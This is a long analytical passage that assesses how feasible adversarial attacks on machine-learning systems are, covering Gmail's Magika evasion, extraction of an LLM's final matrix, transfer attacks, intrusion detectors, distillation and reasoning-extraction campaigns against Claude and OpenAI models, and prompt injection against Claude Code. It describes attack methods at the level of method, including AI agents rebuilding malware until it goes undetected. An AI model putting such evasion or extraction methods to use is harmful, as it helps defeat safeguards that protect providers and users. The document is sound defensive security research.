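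The attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* used gradients to target part of Gmail. Gmail scans attachments in stages because running every advanced scanner on every attachment would take too much computing power. A quick check looks for known malware. A model called Magika then helps identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika misclassifies a PDF, the PDF scanner may never receive it, so the attacker doesn't have to fool that scanner.

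Google had published Magika, including its parameters, and Gmail ran the same version. The researchers, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, guessed that the versions matched and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail. Anyone else could have done the same, so an outsider could mount a white-box attack on this part of a production system.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken in equal parts from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses gradients to find the bytes that influence the result most, tries replacements and keeps the best one. These are the main results:

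| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| The model, and freedom to change any byte | 5 | 90% |
| The model, but the file format must stay valid | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate, trained separately | 10 | 35% |
| 512 surrogates, against the defended model | 50 | 20% |

The first result comes from 1,130 files of 113 types, and the second from seven common types, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. With enough changes, the attack worked on every file of those seven types.

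These success rates are for the model alone, and there is much less evidence that the whole system failed. The abstract links the 90% figure to sending malware over Gmail, but the researchers demonstrated this with a single PDF. They chose one that popular antivirus products didn't detect, so that the first check wouldn't stop it. They also had to remove the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner, however Magika classified them. They then altered the file to deceive older file-type tools. Gmail delivered it to a second account that they controlled, and it opened normally on Ubuntu Linux. On other systems, the victim might have to restore the extension first.

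In describing this test, the researchers don't report what Gmail did with the same file, also without its extension, before they changed the bytes that Magika reads. According to a figure caption, the right scanner would have caught it. That is plausible, but a reported result would have been better evidence, especially for a PDF chosen because other scanners missed it.

Even so, this is a good counterexample to the view that gradients are never worth the effort. Changing a few bytes with a published model and a known algorithm may well be easier than the alternative of writing malware that a specialised scanner can't recognise, which takes a different and probably rarer skill.

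### What Google changed

The researchers first tried defences that keep the production model slightly different from the public one. Retraining it from a new random starting point cut the attack's success rate to 35% for an attacker with one surrogate. But an attacker who trained several surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them did almost as well as one with the real model. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads also failed, because an attacker with up to 4,096 surrogates could bring the success rate back above 90%.

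Adversarial training, which adds attacked files to the training data, lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it protected against changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it protected against 15. A two-point loss would affect a great many files in a service as large as Gmail.

Google deployed a defence that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model processes them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten. More rounds would hide the patterns the model uses and lower its accuracy. An attacker can train surrogate models with other keys, but changes that fool them rarely fool the model with the real key. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

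A real attacker could exceed the 20% success rate at 50 bytes. In most common binary formats, an attacker can make room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes among the first 2,048 without changing what the file does. Magika reads only some of these, but a motivated attacker could still change more than 50. The researchers found that even random changes can fool the defended model if there are enough of them. They also acknowledge that an attacker who can query the model directly will do better than one who relies on surrogates. The number of changed bytes is useful for comparing defences, but it is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

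The secret key changes the feasibility rating. On the ISO/SAE 21434 scale, an attack on a public model that takes an expert up to a month scores 10 points, which is rated as high feasibility. If the attack also requires strictly confidential knowledge, it scores 21, which is rated as low. Attacks that don't need the key would need a separate rating.

### Part of a language model

A model's answers can reveal something about its parameters even if the provider publishes nothing. The usual way to exploit this is to send many inputs and train a substitute on the answers, which researchers call model stealing. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counted 97 papers that propose ways to copy a model's behaviour, 47 of them for image classifiers. They distinguish a copy's accuracy on the original task from its fidelity, which is how often it gives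 the same answer as the target, mistakes included. A copy can also serve as a surrogate for a transfer attack, and they measure this by how many adversarial examples computed on the copy fool the target.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered actual parameters instead. A language model's last step turns an internal vector $g(x)$ with $h$ entries into a score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary:

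$$z(x) = W\,g(x)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each vocabulary entry, often tens of thousands, but only $h$ columns. Every list of scores $z(x)$ is therefore a combination of the same $h$ columns. If an attacker collects more than $h$ lists and puts them side by side in a matrix $Q$, the rank of $Q$ (the number of independent columns) will be $h$, so the attacker learns the size of the model's internal vector. Factoring $Q$ then gives $W$, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

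The APIs returned probabilities for only the few most likely words, but they also let users raise the scores of words they chose. With many queries, an attacker could use these two features to reconstruct the full lists of scores. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire final matrix of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that $h$ was 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the exact value of $h$ for gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost under $2,000.

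OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One suggested remedy was to stop users from combining the two features, which few ordinary customers need to do.

The evidence that an attacker can extract a model's last matrix is unusually strong for a published attack, because the method worked on OpenAI's deployed service and OpenAI could check the answers. But an attacker gains little from it. The last matrix is only one layer, so it can't run as a model, and an attacker can't use it to compute gradients through the other layers. A competitor running an extraction campaign wants the model's abilities, which this method doesn't copy.

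### Transfer attacks on commercial services

An attacker who can't copy the target has to rely on surrogate models that may differ from it in unknown ways. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports a large study of such attacks on the image-recognition services of major cloud providers. Several rules of thumb from laboratory work didn't hold. Simpler surrogates weren't reliably better, and no surrogate architecture was best overall. An attacker therefore can't easily tell which surrogate to use and may have to try several on the real service. This is feasible with a public API, but it takes queries and leaves records.

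The surrogate's training data also matters. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) that transfer studies often give the attacker the same data that the target was trained on. When they made the attacker's knowledge imperfect, the success rate was 33% or less, compared with 100% in the white-box case. More overlap between the two datasets didn't reliably make the attack stronger, so an attacker who can't query the target will have trouble predicting the result.

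The 33% is close to the 35% for a single surrogate in the Gmail study, but neither is a general figure for transfer attacks. The Gmail attackers had similar data and improved greatly by training more models. Succeeding in a third of attempts may also be enough for someone sending malware to thousands of people, though not for someone with only one chance.

### Network intrusion detectors

Attackers are much less likely to have what they need when the target is a network intrusion detector. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) drew an attack tree, a diagram of everything an attack requires, and found that most of its branches end in something an outsider is unlikely to have.

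An attacker doesn't see the detector's output, because alerts go to the network's operators. The model typically uses statistics calculated from the traffic, such as the length of a connection, and the attacker has to guess which ones. Many of these statistics depend on each other. For example, an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. Other statistics describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. The altered traffic must also still be valid and do its damage, which elShehaby and Matrawy say researchers rarely check.

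elShehaby and Matrawy found three more practical approaches in recent papers, each with a drawback. Attackers can add random padding to their packets, but without feedback they may make the traffic easier to detect. They can try to infer the detector's behaviour from response times or processor load, but these also vary for unrelated reasons. They can also train a surrogate on captured traffic, although the study that did this assumed access to half of the target's training data. elShehaby and Matrawy still consider these attacks potentially lethal, a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests.

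Their own experiment tested whether retraining protects a detector. They built three detectors, retrained them daily on a public dataset, and attacked them with gradients from the current model or from one that was one or two days old. The simulated attacker could edit the statistics directly, which gave it far more power than they think realistic. These are the results for PGD, a gradient-based attack that takes many small steps:

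| Malicious traffic detected | No attack | Current gradients | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise accuracy, which makes the attack on the convolutional network look worse than it was. Its accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4% with current gradients, but it still detected 92% of the malicious traffic. Most of its errors were false alarms, because the experiment altered harmless traffic as well. Someone trying to break in unseen gains nothing from those.

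Retraining clearly weakened the attack on the other two detectors, but the attacker used only one outdated model. This is much like the attacker with a single surrogate in the Gmail study, where training more surrogates largely undid the benefit of retraining. Training more surrogates would be harder against an intrusion detector, because the attacker would need suitable traffic data. Lack of access to such data is therefore a better reason than daily retraining to expect attacks to fail.

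In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, the same two researchers found that strong gradient-based attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a small network without any special defence, and over 50% of the time against larger networks with adversarial training. They attribute part of the small network's resistance to gradient masking, meaning that its gradients give an attack little guidance. A model with such gradients can still make mistakes on altered inputs, so the result is weak evidence that the network would resist random padding, which they consider the more practical attack.

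Both papers make a good case that outsiders lack what gradient-based attacks need, but neither includes a test of a commercial intrusion detector.

### How often deployments grant the access

Whether intrusion detectors or Gmail's published model are more typical is partly a question of numbers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked what outsiders can access and compared the answers with the needs of six common types of attack. In the table, "inputs" means that an outsider can submit data to the model:

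| Attack | Access it needs | Respondents whose system grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (corrupting the training data) | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor (training the model to react to a hidden trigger) | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Adversarial examples, white-box | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
| Adversarial examples, black-box | Inputs, but not the model | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
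| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (learning properties of the training data) | Model parameters | 4.8% |

White-box access is rare in this sample, and access to inputs is common. But 4.1% probably underestimates the share of systems open to a white-box attack. Grosse and colleagues counted clients separately from outsiders, although an attacker can become a client by buying the product, as Skylight Cyber's researchers could with Cylance's. Nearly half the respondents (48.1%) also adapt models from third parties. If the original model is public, an attacker may get a good surrogate without any access to the finished system. The percentages also include people who skipped questions, and a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the four main questions about access.

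The poisoning figure leaves out attacks through public data. Many respondents collect some of their training data from public sources, where an attacker might be able to place false examples without access to the company's own files.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can make more queries than real systems allow. In their sample, 36.5% allowed no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.6% had no limit. Few respondents reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, the number that most of the black-box attacks they compared require. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. The higher categories add up to about 24% of the sample, so such an attack is more realistic than the comparison suggests.

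These answers date from 2023 and describe access as the respondents understood it. The respondents were volunteers from many industries, and most were from Europe and North America. The survey is a useful rough guide to what is common, but an engineer can find out what a particular product allows by asking the people who run it.

### Conditions for success

The cases differ mainly in what the attacker could obtain:

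| Target | Copy to study | Outputs the attacker could see | Repeated queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance's antivirus | Installed product | Scores | Unlimited on own computer | Close to 90% of 384 samples accepted |
| Gmail before the defence | Published model | Full outputs of the copy | Unlimited on the copy | 90% on the model; one PDF delivered |
| Gmail after the defence | Outdated public model | Whether Gmail delivers the file | Through Gmail only | 20% on the model with 50 bytes changed |
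| OpenAI's language models | None | Probabilities for likely words | Paid, but cheap | Final matrix for under $20 |
| Network intrusion detectors | None | None | No feedback | No test on a commercial product |

A copy of the model makes the biggest difference for evasion. The attacker can experiment on it unnoticed and without limits, then use the finished attack once. This also defeats the lockout that Evtimov and colleagues recommend, because failed attempts never reach the provider's servers. Without a copy, detailed outputs and cheap queries can be enough, as the attack on OpenAI's models shows. An attacker with none of these can only transfer an attack from a surrogate model that may not match the target, or change inputs blindly.

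A fixed model helps the attacker because work done against it stays useful. But frequent retraining is a weak substitute for secrecy if the new model closely resembles the old one and the attacker has similar training data. The defence in Gmail worked better because it changed the form in which the model received its input and kept the key secret.

Other parts of the system can still block an attack that meets all these conditions, as Facebook's four layers may block spammers. In Gmail, a PDF's file extension was enough to send it to the right scanner, however Magika classified it.

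An analyst can check most of these conditions before reading any attack papers, and they directly affect the scores for knowledge and opportunity. But the conditions can change after the assessment. Publishing a model or returning more detailed outputs may suddenly make an attack more feasible, and Grosse and colleagues warn against security assessments that depend on settings as easy to change as a query limit.

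## Recorded uses of adversarial techniques outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out nearly all of the attacks on cars, APIs and detectors described so far, and they did not intend to harm anyone. People who do intend harm rarely publish their methods. Most records of their attacks come from academics who collected criminals' work and from companies that monitored their own users. These records usually contain some detail about what the attackers did, but much less about how well it worked.

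### Altered images in illicit advertising

On Chinese social media, people advertise pornography, gambling and other banned products by posting explicit pictures with a web address, QR code or messaging ID on them. The platforms prohibit such pictures, so the advertisers alter them to get past automated detectors. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected thousands of these pictures for *Stealthy Porn*, one of the few studies to measure attackers' work on a large scale.

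Between March and August 2018 they downloaded 4,042,698 images from Baidu Tieba, a large forum site, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service. Their program, Malèna, kept images that contained text or a QR code, located the people in them and checked each person separately for explicit content. This works because advertisers can't obscure everything without losing the viewer's interest. Malèna then passed the remaining images to detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and reported only those that at least one of the four missed. It reported 4,353 images, altered in these ways:

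| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick wall | 132 | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 46 | 1.0% |

The advertisers combined at least three of these techniques in 816 of the images. Turning a picture grey removes the skin colour that detectors look for, and one image showed different content on a white background than on a black one. The advertisers also distorted their QR codes. ZBar, an open-source scanner, couldn't read 595 of the 1,430 codes, but the scanner in the WeChat messaging app could, so customers could still use them.

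Each of the four detectors caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, and 35.6% of the images evaded all four. These figures make the alterations look more effective than they are, because Malèna had already discarded every image that all four detectors caught. Yuan and colleagues got better evidence from a separate experiment, in which they applied five kinds of alteration, at four settings each, to 250 ordinary pornographic images and ran the results through the Google and Yahoo detectors. Anyone with a photo editor can make these alterations without knowing anything about the model. With suitable settings, all five made the images harder to detect. Light noise worked about as well as heavy noise. Rotating an image by 45 degrees helped, but rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference.

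It is less clear how well the images avoided removal on the platforms themselves. The crawler continuously visited the newest Tieba posts to catch images before anyone deleted them, so an image's presence in the data doesn't show that it stayed up for long. By 30 August, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that posted these images (89%), while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts (85%) were still active. The sites may police accounts differently, but Weibo also had less time to act because the crawl of Weibo ran later, until 25 August.

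Some of the 4,353 images may also be false alarms. In a test on 500 labelled images, half of them altered advertisements, 91% of the images Malèna flagged were genuine, but it also wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other images. At that rate it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms in the full collection, far more than the total it actually flagged. The test images can't have been typical, so the 91% figure doesn't apply to the full collection. Yuan and colleagues call their finds "confirmed" at one point but don't explain how they confirmed them.

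### Whether the advertisers used gradients

Yahoo had published its detector in 2017, so the advertisers could have used gradients against it. Yuan and colleagues inspected all the images that Malèna reported for any that had evaded all four detectors with an almost invisible change, and found none. To check that Malèna could catch such images, they used a well-known gradient-based method to compute 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's detector. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, but Malèna caught 196. They concluded that the advertisers were probably relying on a fixed set of tricks, "not gradient descent".

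This is stronger evidence than the phishing pages from 2022, because nobody in that study tested whether the reviewers would recognise a gradient-based attack. But the search criteria were so strict that they could have missed one. An image computed against Yahoo's model should fool Yahoo's detector, but it might not fool the other three, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how many of their own 200 images did. The advertisers also had no reason to keep their changes invisible. Nearly half of the images contained added noise, and nobody can tell by looking whether such noise is random or computed.

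The images also come from far fewer advertisers than there are images. Yuan and colleagues linked images that shared a picture or contact details and found 19 campaigns of more than ten images each. The three largest contain 2,458 images. If these 19 were a random sample of all campaigns and none used gradients, as many as 15% of all campaigns could still use them, at 95% confidence.

In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were differently altered versions of a single picture. This pattern is consistent with someone trying changes until one got through, but also with someone who only wanted to keep the platform from recognising a picture it had already removed.

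A smaller search on Twitter found 6 such images among 80,000. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China, which gives advertisers there more reason to alter their images.

### Tools that compute the gradients for the user

Artists provide the clearest case of ordinary people using gradient-based attacks. Glaze and Nightshade, free programs from the University of Chicago, alter a picture before the artist posts it online. They adjust the pixels, within a limit on how visible the change may be, until a surrogate image model's internal description of the picture moves towards another style (Glaze) or another subject (Nightshade). The aim is to make an image generator learn the wrong style or subject if a company trains it on the picture. This is technically a transfer attack, though most people would regard the artist as the defender.

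The artists don't have to know what a gradient is. The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that they don't write an optimiser or that they don't run one. It may well be true that few attackers would write one themselves, but they can run one that someone else has released. On the attack-potential scale, running a finished public program on an ordinary computer scores 0 for time, expertise, knowledge and equipment. An analyst who rates a gradient-based attack as difficult should check whether anyone has released a program that carries it out.

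Artists also have unusually little to lose. Using the software is legal, and if it fails, they are no worse off than if they had posted the unaltered picture. By contrast, a phisher whose page fails loses a victim and perhaps the web domain.

Artists normally can't tell whether these programs protect them, because they can't find out whether a company trained on a particular picture, let alone how the picture affected the model. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) lists protective changes to artists' pictures among the defences that researchers later broke with stronger, adaptive attacks. The artists' case is therefore good evidence that people will use gradient-based tools that are free and easy to use, but not that the tools do what their users want.

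People have also published computed noise patterns for defeating licence-plate readers. A video of such a pattern working is a field demonstration, not an observed attack. Drivers who used one to avoid a toll or a police camera would risk a fine, unlike the artists, so the artists' behaviour doesn't show how many drivers would try it.

### Automated trial and error

Attackers can also automate a search that needs no gradients. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a spying operation against Ukrainian and other European governments, which Anthropic links to the Russian group known as Midnight Blizzard. The operators used Anthropic's model Claude for much of the work. Their AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when one did, changed and rebuilt the malware. The operators had designed the agents to repeat this until the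 malware went undetected.

Anthropic describes the products mainly in terms of signatures and static detection, which may not involve machine learning, so the case is weak evidence about attacks on models. Anthropic also does not say how many attempts the agents needed or how often they succeeded.

The case still weakens the critics' argument that attackers avoid optimisation because it takes more resources. If AI agents can rewrite the malware, an attacker has less reason to limit the number of attempts, unless each attempt risks exposure.

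Anthropic also describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, in which most of the supposed people were AI personas. The studio gave parts of the program different names in each app to defeat the similarity checks that app stores use to link related apps. It also built a component that ran only while a store was reviewing the app. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas talked with at least 25,000 people, so some of the apps evidently reached users. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they don't show how common such methods are.

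### Copying language models through their APIs

The biggest campaigns on record are attempts to copy a model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually larger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. In 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese developers of doing it to Claude without permission, through accounts that it called fraudulent:

| Disclosed | Developers accused | Period | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
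|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Not stated | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax accounts for over 13 million of those exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic made the June accusation in a letter to US lawmakers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) puts the number of accounts at more than 25,000, while The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* puts it at nearly 25,000. The September figures come from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI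 campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts can't be added. But if both counts cover the same kind of traffic, at least 122 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. Either the accusation didn't discourage the operators or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to them.

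The traffic in the June disclosure averaged about 26 exchanges per day for each of the 25,000 accounts, no more than a busy ordinary user might send. A limit on queries per account would hardly have slowed the traffic.

The operators needed so many accounts because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, they used proxy services that resell access and replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Uren describes a grey market that supplies these services with phone numbers, fake IDs and payment systems. Some agents travel to low-income countries to recruit people who can pass an identity check in person. The customers include students, professors and programmers, who pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some proxy services also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers,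 so a company can collect Claude's answers without sending any queries itself.

The totals are harder to interpret because some of the exchanges may have served ordinary users as well as, or instead of, a training run. Anthropic says that proxies mix distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Internazionale also reports an allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and used Claude's responses as training data.

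### The evidence for attribution

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, based on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

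These are sensible grounds, but Anthropic published none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and in the same announcement it uses the campaigns to argue for US export controls on chips. Internazionale reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say the companies copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In its own September report, Anthropic counts seven such Chinese laboratories since February. CyberScoop names five of them, including Xiaomi, which the agencies do not name.

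Some of the agencies' dates don't fit together. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but even so, the details may be unreliable.

OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI, whose models are also a target, attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. The two American companies' findings aren't fully independent, since both say they share indicators of such campaigns with other AI developers. Still, it would be surprising if all these sources were wrong that Chinese developers have copied from American models on a large scale. The exact volumes for each developer are much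 less certain.

### Prompts that extract a model's reasoning

For most of this copying, the operators needed only ordinary requests in enormous numbers, such as variations on an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, and no adversarial inputs. The exception is the attempt to extract a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before its answer. These steps are valuable as training data, and providers now hide or summarise them.

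According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign against its own models that began in early July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the model so that it would reproduce the protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

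OpenAI later tested its defences against this. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered the reasoning behind an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI's own attackers produced these results in the laboratory, so they don't measure how often the real campaigns succeeded. The best sign that real activity continues is that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation.

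### What the copying achieved

The number of exchanges measures the operators' effort but not how much their models improved. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that copying considerably shortens development and lowers its cost, and they call it the "critical core" of these companies' work. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) points out that Alibaba's campaign wasn't necessarily successful, because recent models can respond to suspected distillation by hiding their reasoning and giving deliberately unhelpful answers.

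OpenAI tested part of this question by training two versions of the same model, one on a stronger model's exact reasoning and the other on what ordinary users see, which includes a summary of that reasoning. According to OKDiario, the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the other version did better with less. In this experiment, extracting the hidden reasoning therefore seems to bring a limited advantage over collecting what users see.

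Researchers in this area have tended to assume attackers weaker than the real ones. Libon and colleagues found that in published tests of defences that alter a model's answers, the attacker generally sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. The operators that the US agencies describe switch to another route when a provider blocks them, and check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures.

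Even a small improvement to an attack can matter. Libon and colleagues examined a defence called antidistillation sampling, which steers a model towards wording that should be poor training material for a copy. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these before training required no extra queries or knowledge of the defence, and it made the copy significantly more accurate than the original tests had suggested. Research on copying does not share the flaw critics see in research on evasion, that it assumes an attacker who works harder than real ones do.

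### Instructions planted for AI systems

In a prompt injection, someone places an instruction in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or a file, hoping the system will follow it. Burbano and colleagues did this to driving models with printed signs. Anthropic lists prompt injection among the methods that opportunistic criminals use. It mentions attacks on installations of LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models, and OpenClaw, an AI agent, but the entry gives no number of cases or success rate.

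In a more unusual case, the NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used prompt injections to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. They do not say that it succeeded. An attacker can write such instructions in ordinary language, which fits the view that real attackers guess, but two brief mentions are very little evidence.

### The cases compared

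The following table puts the cases with the best evidence first:

| Case | Technique | Motive | Quality of evidence | Was success measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered advertising images (Yuan and colleagues) | Photo edits; no sign of gradients | Money | Good: outside researchers collected thousands of images, though from few campaigns | On four detectors, with a biased sample; hardly on the platforms |
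| Copying through APIs (Anthropic; NSA, CISA and FBI) | Ordinary prompts in huge numbers | Cheaper and faster model development | Fair: several accusers agree, but they have interests of their own and the underlying records aren't public | Volume only |
| Extraction of hidden reasoning (OpenAI) | Manipulated prompts | Better training data | Fair: accounts from two targeted companies | Only in OpenAI's internal tests |
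| Malware rebuilt until undetected (Anthropic) | Automated trial and error | Espionage | Limited: one company's account, and the detectors may not use machine learning | No |
| Dating apps disguised from app stores (Anthropic) | Evasion designed by hand | Money | Limited: one company's account | Indirectly, by the number of people reached |
| Glaze and Nightshade | Packaged gradient-based software | Protecting artwork | Public tools with willing users, but little evidence of their effect on companies' models | Researchers broke such protections in tests |
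| Prompt injection against Claude Code (NSA, CISA and FBI) | Planted instructions | Use of a competitor's product | Weak: a single sentence | No |

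## What a lack of recorded attacks can show

The recorded attacks on machine-learning models are few, and hardly any involve gradients. It's tempting to conclude that most published attacks deserve a low feasibility rating. Whether that follows depends on why there are so few records, and there are four possible explanations with different consequences:

| Why there is no record | What this would mean for feasibility | Where evidence might be |
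|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried the attack | Nothing, because the rating measures effort and not interest | Almost nowhere |
| Attackers tried and failed | The attack is harder than the papers suggest | Inputs that the product blocked |
| Attackers succeeded and nobody noticed | The attack may be easy | Mistakes of the deployed model that someone discovered later |
| Victims noticed but told nobody | The attack may be easy | Companies' internal files |

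Of the four cases, only failed attempts would support a low rating. The record is empty in all four, so the analyst has to ask how likely an attack was to leave a record.

### The chance of an empty record

Suppose attackers make $N$ attempts over some period. Let $d$ be the probability that someone recognises an attempt as an attack on the model, and $r$ the probability that a recognised attack ends up in a public record. If the attempts are independent and each is unlikely to be recorded, the chance of an empty record is roughly

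$$P(\text{no record}) \approx e^{-N d r}$$

With 20 attempts and values of 10% for both $d$ and $r$, the expected number of records is 0.2, and the record stays empty 82% of the time. It would always stay empty if nobody had tried, so an analyst who sees no records learns very little about whether there were 20 attempts or none. Even 300 attempts would produce no records about 5% of the time.

These values are illustrative, and $d$ varies greatly between products. Someone who fools an identity check to collect money leaves a shortfall in the accounts. A file that gets past a malware detector triggers no alert, and if the detector does block the file, nobody has much reason to ask whether the attacker altered it to fool the model. If a sticker makes a car miss a stop sign, investigators may find the sticker after a crash, but probably nobody will if the driver brakes in time.

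### How the databases collect cases

Anyone can submit published reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. An attack has to become public before it can appear there. The database also covers failures that involved no attacker.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is more specialised. It is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, illustrated with case studies. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, labels each case study an "incident" or an "exercise". An exercise is usually work by researchers or a red team. Outsiders can propose cases. According to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), a recent project made this easier and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

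The July 2026 release has 68 case studies, 18 labeled incidents and 50 labeled exercises. The labels aren't entirely reliable, because one of the incidents was the work of security researchers, who found that the face-recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code open to anyone who registered an account. The other 17 involve a malicious or unknown actor.

Most of the 18 don't involve fooling a model:

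| What happened | Incidents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made inputs to fool a model | 5 | Tax fraud with faked face videos; benefit fraud with wigs and forged IDs; phishing pages; a deepfake tool for sale; malware containing a prompt |
| Someone corrupted training data | 2 | Altered ransomware files on VirusTotal; Microsoft's chatbot Tay |
| Someone copied a model through its API | 1 | The campaigns against Claude disclosed in February 2026 |
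| Someone bypassed a model's safeguards | 1 | A group that sold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service |
| Someone planted a destructive prompt in a programming tool | 1 | Amazon Q |
| Someone exploited ordinary software, accounts or storage | 6 | Stolen cloud credentials; malicious software packages; Clearview AI and others |
| Malware used a language model or its API | 2 | LAMEHUG; SesameOp |

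None of the 18 descriptions mentions gradients, but some of the exercises use them or something close to them. For example, Kaspersky's researchers used a surrogate model to compute changes to malware and got most of the files past one of the company's detectors.

The number 18 is also a count of incidents, and one incident can include several attacks. One covers three companies' campaigns to copy Claude, while another covers one man's actions.

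### What the databases leave out

None of the 68 case studies is about a vehicle. Tencent's and McAfee's attacks on Teslas are missing even from the exercises, although both teams published them years ago. Yuan and colleagues' altered advertising images are also missing, although they are among the best evidence of real evasion. ATLAS leaves out published attacks, so a car maker can't conclude much from the fact that it lists none on cars.

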